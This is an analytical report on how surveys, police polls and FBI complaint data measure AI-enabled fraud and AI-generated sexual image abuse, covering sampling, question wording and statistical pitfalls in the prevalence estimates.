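The institute's main survey covers crimes that have already happened. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports the answers of 10,593 computer users from online panels, surveyed between May and July 2025. In the previous 12 months, 11.4 per cent had been victims of online fraud or scams. After adjusting for differences between the samples, Voce and Morgan found that the rate rose from 9.7 per cent in 2024 to 11.1 per cent in 2025. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap between random samples of this size, but panel members are not a random sample.

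The rise can't be attributed to AI. None of the report's 26 tables and 33 charts mentions AI in its title, and its four main categories (harassment, malware, identity crime, and fraud) describe what the criminal did, regardless of the tools used. The most common frauds were online buying and selling scams, which made up 37.7 per cent of victims' most recent incidents. A seller who never sends the goods may or may not have used AI to write the listing.

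This rise is not directly comparable with the 11 per cent increase in fraud that ONS found in England and Wales, because the two figures count different things. The English and Welsh increase came from bank and credit account fraud. Voce and Morgan put the compromise of financial accounts under identity crime, and it fell from 17.7 to 15.8 per cent of respondents. They suggest that banks' stronger controls may be part of the reason.

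The best recent measurement for the United States is *United States of Scams* (2026), for which the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026. Gallup recruits its panel mainly by dialling random telephone numbers, so the results represent the whole population more reliably than those of a panel that people choose to join. Gallup asked whether, in 2025, a scammer had deceived the respondent or someone in their household "into losing money or providing access to a financial account". It left out cases in which no money was lost. Six per cent of adults said they had been victims themselves, and another 4 per cent said someone else in their household had been. Because the question covers exactly one calendar year, forecasters could use the result to settle a forecast for 2025, which they can't do with ONS's headline figure.

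*A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), a brief for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, reports that a third of American adults had experienced fraud or a scam in the previous year, five times Gallup's share. It uses answers from 3,812 people in the Understanding America Study, a University of Southern California panel survey, collected in December 2024 and January 2025. The survey defined fraud and scams as situations in which someone "takes or tries to take your money", with or without deception, so it included unsuccessful scam calls and stolen card numbers. Gallup's definition excludes unsuccessful calls, and it includes stolen card numbers only if the thief personally tricked the victim.

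| Survey | Sample | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voce and Morgan | 10,593 Australian computer users, online panels | 12 months before May–July 2025 | Online fraud and scams | 11.4% |
| Gallup | 5,173 US adults, random recruitment | Calendar year 2025 | Deception that cost the respondent money | 6% |
| Bera | 3,812 US adults, weighted to the population | 12 months before December 2024–January 2025 | Money taken or an attempt to take it, by deception or without permission | 33% |

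The gap between the two American results, Gallup's 6 per cent and Bera's 33 per cent, seems to come mostly from what the surveys counted, and very little from different estimates of how many Americans lose money. Bera estimates that victims had $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses, with an average loss of nearly $2,400. If that is the average for people with unrefunded losses, there were about 18 million of them, or 7 per cent of adults. That is close to Gallup's figure, although Gallup also counts victims who later got their money back, and Bera also includes theft without any deception.

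### Losses and the scams nobody reports

Gallup also estimated the total loss at $68 billion by multiplying the share of victims by the adult population and the average loss of $4,371. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few people lose very large sums while the median loss was $500. Losses could rise by half in a year and the new total would still be inside the old interval. The estimate of the share of victims is much more precise. Gallup's sample size and weighting imply a range of roughly 5 to 6.5 per cent, so the survey should test forecasts of the number of victims more precisely than forecasts of dollar losses.

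A forecast in dollars also has to specify whose losses it counts. Bera quotes an estimate from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, that consumers lose $196 billion a year when unreported cases are included. That is nearly five times Bera's own total, which leaves out refunded money. The two figures use different definitions and methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

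Many scams are never reported to the authorities. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 13 per cent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement and 18 per cent to state or local police, compared with 55 per cent to a bank and 25 per cent to a payment app. Among those who told nobody, three-quarters said they had not expected a report to get their money back. In Bera's analysis, 77 per cent of people who had money taken from an account told their bank or the company involved, and about 8 per cent told the police. Banks must therefore know of many more scams than the authorities do.

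Victims are also more likely to report larger losses. They reported 3 per cent of scams under $125 to federal authorities, compared with 20 per cent of those that cost $2,000 or more. These percentages are imprecise because only 59 people in the sample had reported to these authorities at all, but the direction is what one would expect. This pattern means that complaints would rise if AI helped scammers take more from each victim, even if they reached no more victims. An analyst could mistake that rise for an increase in the number of scams.

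### How many of the scams involved AI

Unlike the other fraud surveys, Gallup asked about AI directly. Twelve per cent of respondents from affected households ticked AI or a deepfake in a list of features the scam might have included. That is about 57 of 472 people, and Gallup's margin of error implies a range of roughly 9 to 15 per cent. If the share is the same among respondents who were themselves the victims, about 1.8 million American adults (0.7 per cent) lost money in 2025 to a scam they believed had used AI.

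Gallup's survey comes closer than the other fraud surveys to measuring what a misuse forecaster wants, but it relies on what respondents believed. Gallup let them decide whether AI was involved and warns that they may find it hard to tell. Some will have missed a cloned voice, and others will have suspected one because the caller was unusually convincing. The question is also broad enough to include a fraudulent shop with AI-generated product photographs. A customer who lost $50 to that shop might have lost the same amount to one with stolen photographs. The 1.8 million figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people would have kept their money if AI had not existed.

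How victims are asked about AI probably matters too. In Britain, victims identified AI in 956 fraud reports, about 0.3 per cent of direct reports to Report Fraud over roughly the same period and a fortieth of Gallup's share. Gallup gave every victim AI as an option, while someone reporting a fraud may never think to mention it. This is a more plausible explanation for the gap than American scammers using AI forty times as often as British ones.

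Companies that sell protection against scams sometimes report even higher figures. One vendor claims that one in four Americans has received a deepfake call, which would be about 67 million people. This need not contradict Gallup, because the claim measures exposure to calls, and most people hang up. In Gallup's survey, 41 per cent of adults said that scammers tried to reach them at least once a day. But the vendor's figure is weaker evidence than the 12 per cent, because a person who hangs up after ten seconds has even less information than a victim for judging whether the voice was artificial.

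The published results of official crime surveys have so far been of little help, although these surveys would be well suited to asking about AI because they are large and repeat their questions every year. The 2024 Australian module asked about people's worries and expectations about AI, not their experience of AI-enabled crime. ONS's fraud totals don't show how many incidents involved AI. The main American survey doesn't cover fraud, so a question about AI there would miss scams.

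An AI question in the England and Wales survey could be much more informative than Gallup's. The 4.5 million fraud incidents correspond to some 2,800 in the survey's sample, about six times the number of affected households in Gallup's, and adding a question to the victim module would take interviewers only seconds. Victims would still have to guess whether AI was involved, as they did in Gallup's survey, but asking every year could at least show a trend in what they notice.

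### AI-generated sexual images

It is easier to ask adults about AI when they have been victims of AI-generated sexual images, since the image itself is the crime. The largest recent result comes from a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7 per cent of them had experienced such abuse since turning 18. A respondent counted as a victim if someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to. Almost 87 per cent of victims described at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

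A market-research company recruited the respondents. The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) reports that the researchers had already published studies from the same data, with funding from Google. One of these was *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026). PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes its sample as 7,231 people recruited online by the company, Sago. That study came out in February, so the answers behind November's headlines were at least nine months old.

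The same data provide a rough check on the 7 per cent victimization rate. According to Döring and Le (2026), 3.2 per cent of respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images, and 18.0 per cent had viewed them. We would expect fewer admitted perpetrators than victims, because one person can target several others and some perpetrators will lie. The 3.2 per cent is therefore compatible with the 7 per cent, but it would also be compatible with a true victimization rate of 4 or 10 per cent.

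Two years earlier, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) had reported the ten-country figure of 2.2 per cent. The two results do not show that the crime tripled, because the new survey covers three countries instead of ten and its total explicitly includes threats. Either difference could change a small percentage substantially. To measure growth, researchers would have to ask the original questions of a comparable sample in the same countries.

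The recall period is also a problem for forecasters. "Since turning 18" covers 40 years for a 58-year-old and one year for a 19-year-old, though nearly all the AI abuse must be recent. A cumulative figure like this keeps growing as long as there are new victims. If the 7 per cent had built up evenly over three years, a repeat survey one year later would find about 9 per cent, even if the number of new victims each year stayed the same.

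### Why do more men than women report it?

In the RMIT-led survey, 10.2 per cent of men and 3.8 per cent of women reported AI-generated image abuse. If about half the sample were men, the sampling error on each figure is a percentage point or less, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap is surprising because Bengio and colleagues conclude that non-consensual AI sexual imagery "overwhelmingly targets women and girls".

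The difference may arise partly because some studies count images and videos online, while surveys count people. A thousand fake videos of one actress add a thousand to a count of videos but at most one to a survey's count of victims. Most of the material online could therefore show women even if more men had been targeted at least once.

Threats probably also affect how many male and female victims surveys find. In sextortion, a blackmailer threatens to release intimate images unless the victim pays or does as they are told. The New Daily's *‘You’re not alone’* (2024) reports on an earlier RMIT survey in ten countries, in which about 14.5 per cent of adults had faced such a threat. In Australia the figure was almost 16 per cent, and men were more likely than women to have been victims. A blackmailer with a nudify app can now make a fake nude from a profile photograph. The blackmailer has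 to tell the victim about the image, but a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague for himself has good reason to keep them secret. If men are more often blackmailed and women more often targeted in secret, a survey will find a larger share of the male victims, because more of them will know about the images.

The high rate among men is a little less surprising given research on image-based abuse in general, most of which involves real photographs. Flynn and McCook surveyed 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand and found that 37.7 per cent had experienced image-based abuse since the age of 16, with no overall effect of gender. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found a rate of 22.6 per cent across ten countries, again similar for men and women. Equal rates are therefore normal in surveys of this kind, but they don't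 explain why men would report more abuse than women when AI is involved.

Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate study of 16- to 18-year-olds in Australia. Girls suffered more online sexual victimization overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be the target when AI was involved. This makes it less likely that the Sago result is a fluke of one sample, caused by a few careless or joking answers greatly inflating a small percentage. Men may give more such answers, however, so young men's answers could be unreliable in both studies.

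Researchers could test whether sextortion explains the gap by breaking the 10.2 and 3.8 per cent down into images made, images shared and threats. If the gap is mostly in threats, sextortion is the likely cause. If men also report far more images made of them, sextortion can't fully explain the gap, and researchers should examine more closely how men understood the question, for instance whether they included pictures that friends had made as a joke.

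Victim counts also don't measure how badly the abuse affects people. Women in the RMIT-led survey reported more negative reactions than men did, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. Umbach, Henry and Beard likewise found greater harm among women, though men and women were victimized at similar rates. A forecaster who predicted only the number of victims would conclude that AI-generated sexual images are mainly a problem for men, even though women might well suffer most of the serious harm.

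## What do surveys of young people find about AI-generated sexual images?

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app to make fake nudes of more than 30 girls at the school. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the boys took the girls' faces from social media and that the school suspended only one boy, temporarily.

Population surveys are better suited to measuring AI-generated sexual images than any other kind of AI misuse. If a fake nude circulates among people who know the girl in it, she will probably hear about it. She will know that she never posed for it, though she may not be able to tell whether it was made with AI or edited by hand. The person who made it is often also at school, so one youth survey can cover both of them.

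Official records miss nearly all cases of sexual deepfakes of children. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries. Victims took fewer than 1 per cent of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than four in ten. They already knew the perpetrator in 57 per cent of cases. These figures cover every kind of sexual abuse through digital technology, including unwanted pictures and requests, so the reporting rate for deepfakes could be higher. Even if it were ten times higher, official records would still miss nine cases in ten.

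### Who answered the questions

The survey with the clearest published wording is Australian. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 through an online panel in March and April 2026. It asked whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of them online or by phone without consent, and asked those who said yes whether any of the incidents involved AI. In total, 6.4 per cent said yes to the first question, and 26.0 per cent of those said yes to the second. That is 1.7 per cent of the whole sample, or about 32 people.

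The largest international project is Disrupting Harm, run by UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. Its second round surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 at home in each of 11 countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year, and that in some countries the rate was 1 in 25. The researchers calculated the 1.2 million by multiplying each country's rate by its number of children online, so most of those children were never interviewed. If no country's rate was above 1 in 25, at most about 440 of the roughly 11,000 children interviewed reported a deepfake.

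UNICEF Innocenti later gave a total of 1.1 million for nine countries. That total does not include Morocco and Tunisia, which Arab News' *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* (2026) lists among the original 11, so the change does not indicate a decline.

Two American surveys recruited teenagers aged 13 to 17 through their parents. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,314 teenagers in November and December 2025. A parent on an opt-in panel read a consent form and handed the device to the teenager, who also had to agree. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 557 teenagers, who were recruited in a similar way, except that parents could read all the questions first.

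Common Sense Media also cites results from Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, and from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) describes a survey in Brazil by the online-safety organisation SaferNet Brasil. The survey's 679 respondents were mostly male and mostly aged 16 to 21, and were not a representative sample.

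| Question | Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you been a victim? | Cubitt and colleagues | Australians, 16–18 | 1.7% (image shared, AI involved, before age 18) |
| | UNICEF | Internet users, 12–17, 11 countries | Up to 4% in some countries (past year) |
| | SaferNet Brasil | Brazilians, mostly 16–21 | 5.3% |
| | Thorn, 2025 | Young people | 6% |
| | Steel | Americans, 13–17 | 36.3% (image made without consent) |
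| Have you made one? | Common Sense Media | Americans, 13–17 | 8% (any AI sexual content) |
| | SaferNet Brasil | Brazilians, mostly 16–21 | 62 of 501 boys, none of 91 girls |
| | Steel | Americans, 13–17 | 55.3% (of themselves, with a nudify app) |
| Have you seen one? | Common Sense Media | Americans, 13–17 | 44% (any AI sexual content) |
| | SaferNet Brasil | Brazilians, mostly 16–21 | 40.4% (circulating in their school) |
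| Do you know of a case? | Thorn, 2024 | Minors, 9–17 | 10% (know someone who made one of a child) |
| | CDT, 2025 | American high-school students | 12% (have heard of one, linked to their school) |
| | Thorn, 2025 | Young people | 13% (know a victim) |
| | Common Sense Media | Americans, 13–17 | 13% (know someone who made AI sexual content) |

### How many have been victims?

The highest victimization rate in the table is more than 20 times the lowest, partly because the surveys asked different questions. Cubitt and colleagues counted only shared images, whereas Steel counted any that someone had made. UNICEF asked about one year, and the Australian question covered all of childhood.

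The Australian figure is probably too low. Respondents who didn't know whether AI was involved, or preferred not to say, counted as cases without AI. Respondents also reached the question about AI only if they first said that someone had shared sexual images "of" them. A girl who thinks of a fake nude as a picture of somebody else's body may answer no to that first question.

Common Sense Media (2026) found that 11 per cent of all teenagers had seen AI-generated sexual material of themselves or someone they knew. The headline announcing the study put the figure at almost a quarter of teenagers, but that was the share (24 per cent) among those who had seen any AI-generated sexual material. About 5 per cent of all teenagers had seen material showing themselves, but not all of them are victims, because some had made the material. Among boys who had created AI sexual content, 24 per cent had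 created some of themselves.

The earlier finding that boys were more likely than girls to be the target when AI was involved also comes from the Australian study. Among those who had suffered online sexual victimization of either kind (image-sharing or sexual requests from an adult), 26.6 per cent of boys and 9.0 per cent of girls said that AI had played a part. The difference is statistically significant but rests on roughly 27 boys and 15 girls. The percentages also include cases in which adults used AI to write messages or disguise a voice. SaferNet Brasil's separate list of 17 deepfake incidents in Brazilian schools has at least 222 victims, all girls or women. Both findings could be true if adult strangers mostly use AI to target boys, while classmates mostly use it to target girls. Researchers could check this by asking victims what the AI was used for.

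### Which parents say yes?

Differences in wording can't plausibly explain Steel's 36 per cent, or the 55 per cent of the sample who had used a nudify app on themselves. A review that Steel cites found that 14.8 per cent of adolescents had sent ordinary sexual images. Teenagers might be more willing to use an app because they don't have to undress, but a nearly fourfold difference is hard to believe.

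The more likely explanation is who took part. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, 967 agreed (under 11 per cent). Steel acknowledges that the children of those who refused may use AI differently. In the most extreme case, if none of those children had ever been a victim, the rate among all these families would be 3.9 per cent, close to what other surveys find. This is not an estimate of the true rate, but it shows how much the result depends on families that Steel could not question.

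It's also unclear who answered the survey. Of the 936 people who agreed to continue, 264 then gave an age outside 13 to 17, although the panel company had selected them as teenagers. Some of them may have been parents, and any parent who entered their child's age instead would have stayed in the sample.

A fifth of the final respondents, about 110 people, said that a parent was present. Steel found no significant difference between their answers and the others', but this is only slightly reassuring because the group was small and parental presence was not randomly assigned. The answer scale may also have inflated the totals. It offered "never" and four degrees of "yes", so a respondent who clicked at random would count as a yes four times in five.

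Requiring parental consent can bias a survey in either direction. Parents whose child has been through an incident may welcome the questions, or may want to spare the child any more of them. Strict parents may refuse, and their children may have less access to nudify apps or be better at hiding their use. Researchers can reduce the problem by interviewing people who are old enough to consent for themselves and asking about their earlier teens, but the answers then describe events from years before. In the Australian sample, the median age at which someone first shared a respondent's image was 14, two to four years before the survey, which is long enough for nudify apps to have changed considerably.

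Teenagers' own refusals can also skew the results. Cubitt and colleagues sent 39,196 invitations to get their 1,894 respondents. Panels turn people away once a quota is full, so the other 95 per cent did not all refuse, but the respondents could still differ a lot from other teenagers.

### Seeing an image

Far more teenagers have seen AI-generated sexual content than have been victims of it, because one image can reach thousands of people. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44 per cent of respondents had at some time seen sexual content that they believed was AI-generated. The definition included people in revealing clothing, and 76 per cent of those who had seen any had seen fictional characters. Steel cites a 2024 report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 14 per cent of children under 16 had come across a sexualised AI image or video in the past year. The American rate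 is about three times as high, but the Americans were older on average, answered a year later and could count anything they had ever seen.

Respondents' beliefs about what is AI-generated may also become less accurate as the images improve. SaferNet Brasil's question is more useful for forecasting the number of victims, because it is about images that had circulated in the respondent's own school. But if 400 pupils see the same picture, all of them can truthfully answer yes, so the number of yes answers can't be read as the number of victims.

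### Knowing of a case

The same multiplication affects questions about knowing someone. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of pupils have been victims, and that each respondent would hear about it if it happened to any of 100 peers. The chance that none of the 100 is a victim is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the share of respondents who know of a case is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 = 9.5 per cent

Nearly one pupil in ten can know of a case even if only one in a thousand is a victim. A newspaper that reported this as "one in ten pupils affected by deepfakes" would overstate the number of victims almost a hundredfold.

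CDT's survey result can't be converted into the share of people depicted without knowing how many people each student would hear about. In the survey, 12 per cent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. If each student would hear about a deepfake of any of 100 people, applying the formula in reverse implies that 0.13 per cent of those people had been depicted. The estimate is 0.64 per cent if each would hear about only 20 people, and 0.013 per cent if news reaches a whole school of 1,000, which is a fiftyfold range. The number of people each student would hear about can also rise when an incident gets into the local news.

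Thorn's 2025 results suggest that young people hear about far fewer than 100 peers. If 6 per cent were victims and every respondent heard about 100 others, almost all of them would know a victim. Only 13 per cent did, which under the formula means the average respondent hears about just over two people.

Secrecy could be the reason, since respondents can report a friend's experience only if the friend has told them. Cubitt and colleagues make this point and conclude that such reports undercount. They cite a 2021 Australian study in which 64 per cent of people whose sexual images had been shared told someone, and about half of those told a friend first. That is roughly a third of victims, so a respondent whose five close friends were all victims could expect to hear from fewer than two of them. But false positives among the 6 per cent, or a concentration of victims in a few schools, would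 produce the same pattern.

The formula assumes that victims are spread at random, but in schools they are clustered. The incidents on SaferNet Brasil's list had an average of 13 victims each, and Westfield had more than 30. Suppose there are 1,000 victims across 1,000 schools with 1,000 pupils each. If the victims are scattered at random, the formula predicts that 9.5 per cent of pupils will know of a case. If they are in groups of 30, only 33 schools are affected, and 95 per cent of pupils in those schools will know of a case, which is just 3.2 per cent of all pupils. A "knows someone" question would therefore give a figure three times as high in the first case, even though the number of victims is the same.

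Clustering also makes surveys that recruit through schools less precise than their sample sizes suggest. If researchers picked 50 of those 1,000 schools at random and questioned all 50,000 pupils in them, they would still have about an 18 per cent chance of picking none of the affected schools and finding no victims. Spreading the same number of pupils across more schools would make the survey more precise.

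Schools can refuse to take part, and a school that has just had an incident has a clear motive to refuse. If half of the 33 affected schools refused and all the others agreed, the survey would miss half the victims, and weighting by age and sex would not correct for this. Asking teachers instead is unlikely to work. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports on an Education Week survey in which many educators knew little about the risk of deepfakes. Pupils seem to have noticed, since only 19 per cent of SaferNet Brasil's respondents thought their school would know how to respond. Some feared that staff would blame the victim, which is also a reason not to disclose an incident on a questionnaire that a teacher hands out.

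### What researchers can't ask a child

Adult crime surveys follow a "yes" with detailed questions that screen out mistaken reports. Researchers who survey minors about sexual images have much less freedom. They can't ask to see the picture, which would be illegal to possess, and they can't show a 13-year-old examples. Common Sense Media defined AI-generated sexual content for its respondents but avoided the term "child sexual abuse material", which might make a teenager stop answering, even though it applies to such images of anyone under 18.

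Steel's survey was also anonymous, because making a sexual image of a minor is a serious crime in the United States. It kept no network addresses and had no free-text boxes, in case respondents gave away their identity. This protected the teenagers and probably made them franker, but it also meant that nobody could ask the 202 who reported a non-consensual image what had happened.

Children also need a way to decline a question. *Surveying Children And Young People On Sensitive Topics* (2025), a British project that consulted researchers, children and survivors of abuse, advises survey designers to consider how they word opt-out answers and introduce difficult questions. Analysts must then decide how to count respondents who opt out. Treating them all as "no", as Cubitt and colleagues did for AI involvement, gives a cautious estimate. Publishing a second estimate that excludes them would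 show how much this choice affects the result.

Very little of this research covers younger children. Ofcom commissioned a trial of a questionnaire for under-13s on harmful online content, and its *School survey* describes ethical, legal and safeguarding risks that the designers had to address before surveying children in a classroom. Steel found no difference in victimization between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. If that is right, the problem starts at ages that most of these surveys exclude.

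### What the makers can report

Victims can't report images they don't know exist, so the only survey evidence on those images comes from people who say they have made them. These self-reports are also direct evidence of how widely people use AI to make sexual images.

In Common Sense Media's survey, 8 per cent of teenagers had made AI-generated sexual content (11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls). This figure includes pictures of cartoon characters, so it is not a rate of offending against classmates. Among respondents who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63 per cent said some of it showed themselves or people they knew, and 51 per cent said some of it showed fictional people. A forecaster would want a narrower question about images of real people made without their consent.

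In SaferNet Brasil's sample, 62 boys said they had made a sexual deepfake, while only about 36 respondents of either sex said that someone had targeted them. The RMIT-led survey of adults found the opposite, with twice as many victims as people who admitted making, sharing or threatening to share an image. The Brazilian sample contained five times as many boys as girls, which could explain the difference if most victims are girls. Many victims may also not know that someone made an image of them, or some boys may have been joking when they answered. A survey with equal numbers of boys and girls from the same schools would remove the sex imbalance as a possible explanation.

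None of the 91 girls reported making a deepfake, but in a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Girls may also be less willing than boys to admit making one, because more of them were certain that making a fake nude of someone without consent is a crime (87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent of boys).

With better questions, researchers could use makers' answers to estimate how many victims are unaware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of pupils have each made fake nudes of three schoolmates. If no two makers chose the same person, 6 per cent of pupils have been depicted. If only 3 per cent report this, about half of the victims don't know or won't tell. The total would be lower than 6 per cent if some makers chose the same people, so the survey should also ask makers whether others had made images of the people they depicted.

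Makers also know which app they used and can say what they would have done without it. A nudify app makes the work faster for a boy who had already pasted classmates' heads onto pornographic pictures by hand, but a boy who had never tried because he didn't know how may not have offended at all without the app. People are unreliable judges of what they would otherwise have done, and a teenager may find it convenient to blame the app. Asking about earlier attempts would still give forecasters some evidence of uplift, which victims can't provide.

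## What do police polls and reported-crime figures show?

A police officer may find a fake nude on a pupil's phone before the girl in it knows it exists. Aoukar, Maddox and Apple (2026), in *Generative AI*, describe a case from North Carolina in which a child psychiatrist used AI to make explicit images from old photographs of a former classmate. One showed her waiting for the bus with other 15-year-olds. She was 40 when she spoke at his sentencing, so a survey of children would have left her out.

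Police polls and complaint data include some cases that population surveys miss, but it is hard to get from their figures to a prevalence.

### A poll of 107 officers

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a poll in which 56 per cent of law-enforcement professionals had encountered nudify tools used on minors. The figure comes from *Generative AI*, which Bracket Foundation, the philanthropic arm of an investment firm, published in September 2024. The foundation produced it with Value for Good, a Berlin consultancy, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute.

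In an anonymous poll in April and May 2024, Value for Good received answers from 107 officers in 28 countries, fewer than four per country on average. The report does not describe how Value for Good recruited them, and says that the results "make no claim of global representation". In the main question, officers reported which of several things they had encountered, including nudify tools used on minors, AI alterations of existing abuse images, fake abuse images of famous people, blackmail, grooming, and websites that sold models or instructions. More than half the officers had encountered AI-generated abuse material of some kind.

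The 56 per cent figure is about 60 of the 107 officers polled. Ó Ciardha and colleagues present it as evidence that the use of nudify tools on minors is rising, but a single poll can't show a rise. The poll is also two and a half years old, which is a long time for this technology.

The report compares four countries. Portuguese officers mostly saw nudify apps, British officers saw fake images of famous people, and Nigerian officers saw financial crimes such as blackmail. Canadian officers reported the widest range. With so few respondents per country, responses from one specialist unit could produce any of these patterns. Portuguese officers also said that AI-generated material was easy to recognise, while officers in the other three countries found it difficult. Bracket Foundation suggests that the images in Portugal may have been cruder, or that officers there may not have noticed the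 more realistic ones.

Some of the other police figures in the report are based on even less evidence. Its claim that American law enforcement finds AI-generated material in about half of its seizures comes from an interview with one forensic examiner in Phoenix. The estimate that at least one child in every British school has a nudify app also comes from an interview with one officer, but Aoukar and colleagues repeated it in 2026 as the view of "U.K. law enforcement". The report puts American sextortion cases in 2023 at 26,700,000, which must be an error, probably by a factor of a thousand. The same page says the main American hotline received an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, or about 42,000 a year.

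### What 56 per cent of officers implies

An officer who has handled hundreds of cases is likely to have met at least one that involved AI, even if such cases are rare. The formula for pupils who know of a victim works here too, with cases in place of peers. Several very different shares of AI cases fit the poll's result:

| Cases handled by each officer | Share of cases involving AI that would give 56 per cent |
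|---|---|
| 8 | 10 per cent |
| 82 | 1 per cent |
| 820 | 0.1 per cent |

The published results don't include the officers' caseloads, so the poll is compatible with a hundredfold range in how common these cases were. Bracket Foundation also asked 103 parents, teachers and health workers, and only a little over 5 per cent had come across nudify apps. Both results could be consistent with the same prevalence, because an investigator sees far more cases than a parent does.

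Repeating the poll would not necessarily reveal a trend, because it asks whether officers have ever encountered a case involving AI. Suppose each officer had handled 82 cases by 2024 and handled another 82 over the next year, and that 1 per cent of cases involved AI throughout. The share of officers who had encountered such a case would rise from 56 to 81 per cent, which news reports would probably describe as a surge in AI misuse.

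Training could have the same effect. In the poll, 79 per cent of officers said they lacked the training to distinguish AI-generated abuse material, and about 70 per cent found the task difficult. If officers recognised only half of the AI cases they handled, training them to recognise every case would also raise the result from 56 to 81 per cent.

Officers who investigate online child abuse are more likely to answer such a poll than officers who direct traffic. This skew is reasonable if the aim is to learn about online child abuse, but the result then describes specialists rather than the whole force. If specialists made up 5 per cent of a police force and no other officers had encountered a case, the 56 per cent of specialists who had would be 2.8 per cent of the force.

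Sponsors can also influence a poll through the questions they choose and the results they publicise. Bracket Capital, which funded this one, invests in technology companies, and the experts the researchers interviewed included staff of two firms that make forensic software. The report recommends, among other things, that police explore new tools. There is no sign that this distorted the answers, and one of the software experts, Tom Oldroyd of Semantics21, was sceptical of companies that claimed they could detect AI images. Still, a poll in which officers say they need better tools is useful to anyone who sells them, so readers should want to see the full questionnaire.

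A better poll would ask each officer to review their last 20 cases and record how many involved AI and how they knew. With 107 officers, that would cover 2,140 cases. If 1 per cent of those involved AI, the officers would find about 21, enough for a rough estimate of the share among cases that reach specialists.

### Early warning

Police are much better at describing how a crime works than at measuring how common it is. Officers and child-protection specialists told Bracket Foundation that offenders were altering photographs of real abuse to look artificial, for instance by adding a sixth finger, so they could claim they thought no child was involved. They also described offenders who made models of particular children at the request of fathers, uncles and neighbours. Victims could hardly report either practice, and evaluators unaware of them would be unlikely to test for them.

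Officers don't need a representative sample to report a method of AI misuse, and they can do so within days, whereas a survey with a 12-month recall period takes more than a year to plan, run and publish. Evaluators can then add the method to their tests, and survey designers can write a question about it. If the Nigerian officers were right that AI-generated images were mainly used for blackmail in their country, a youth survey there that covered only images shared at school would miss most of the problem.

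Police operations can also reveal how a crime is organised. Aoukar and colleagues describe a Europol investigation of a platform where anyone with a password could watch AI-generated abuse. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. These figures are a minimum for one platform and depend on how many officers worked on the case, but they show that the material had an organised and possibly paying audience.

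### The FBI's AI label

The most detailed official figures on fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims report online crime. The FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints in April 2026 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints among the million received in 2025, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud.

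| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6bn | $632m (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0bn | $30m (1.0%) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929m | $19m (2.0%) |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 (2.0%) | $122m | $3m (2.4%) |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 (0.4%) | $32m | $0 |
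| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9bn | $893m (4.3%) |

According to an appendix, a complaint counts as AI-related if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The reference need not be to the criminal's methods. A complaint about a fake trading platform that advertised an AI investment robot would qualify, even if the robot was a web page with made-up numbers. Fraudsters are likely to offer such investments because AI has been fashionable to invest in. This could greatly affect the total, because investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, and complaints that also mention cryptocurrency make up 74 per cent.

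The definition also misses every victim who never suspected AI. For example, a man may still believe that a woman wrote the affectionate messages a chatbot sent him for a year. Investigators could correct some of these errors, and the FBI says its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the label still reflects what complaints mention.

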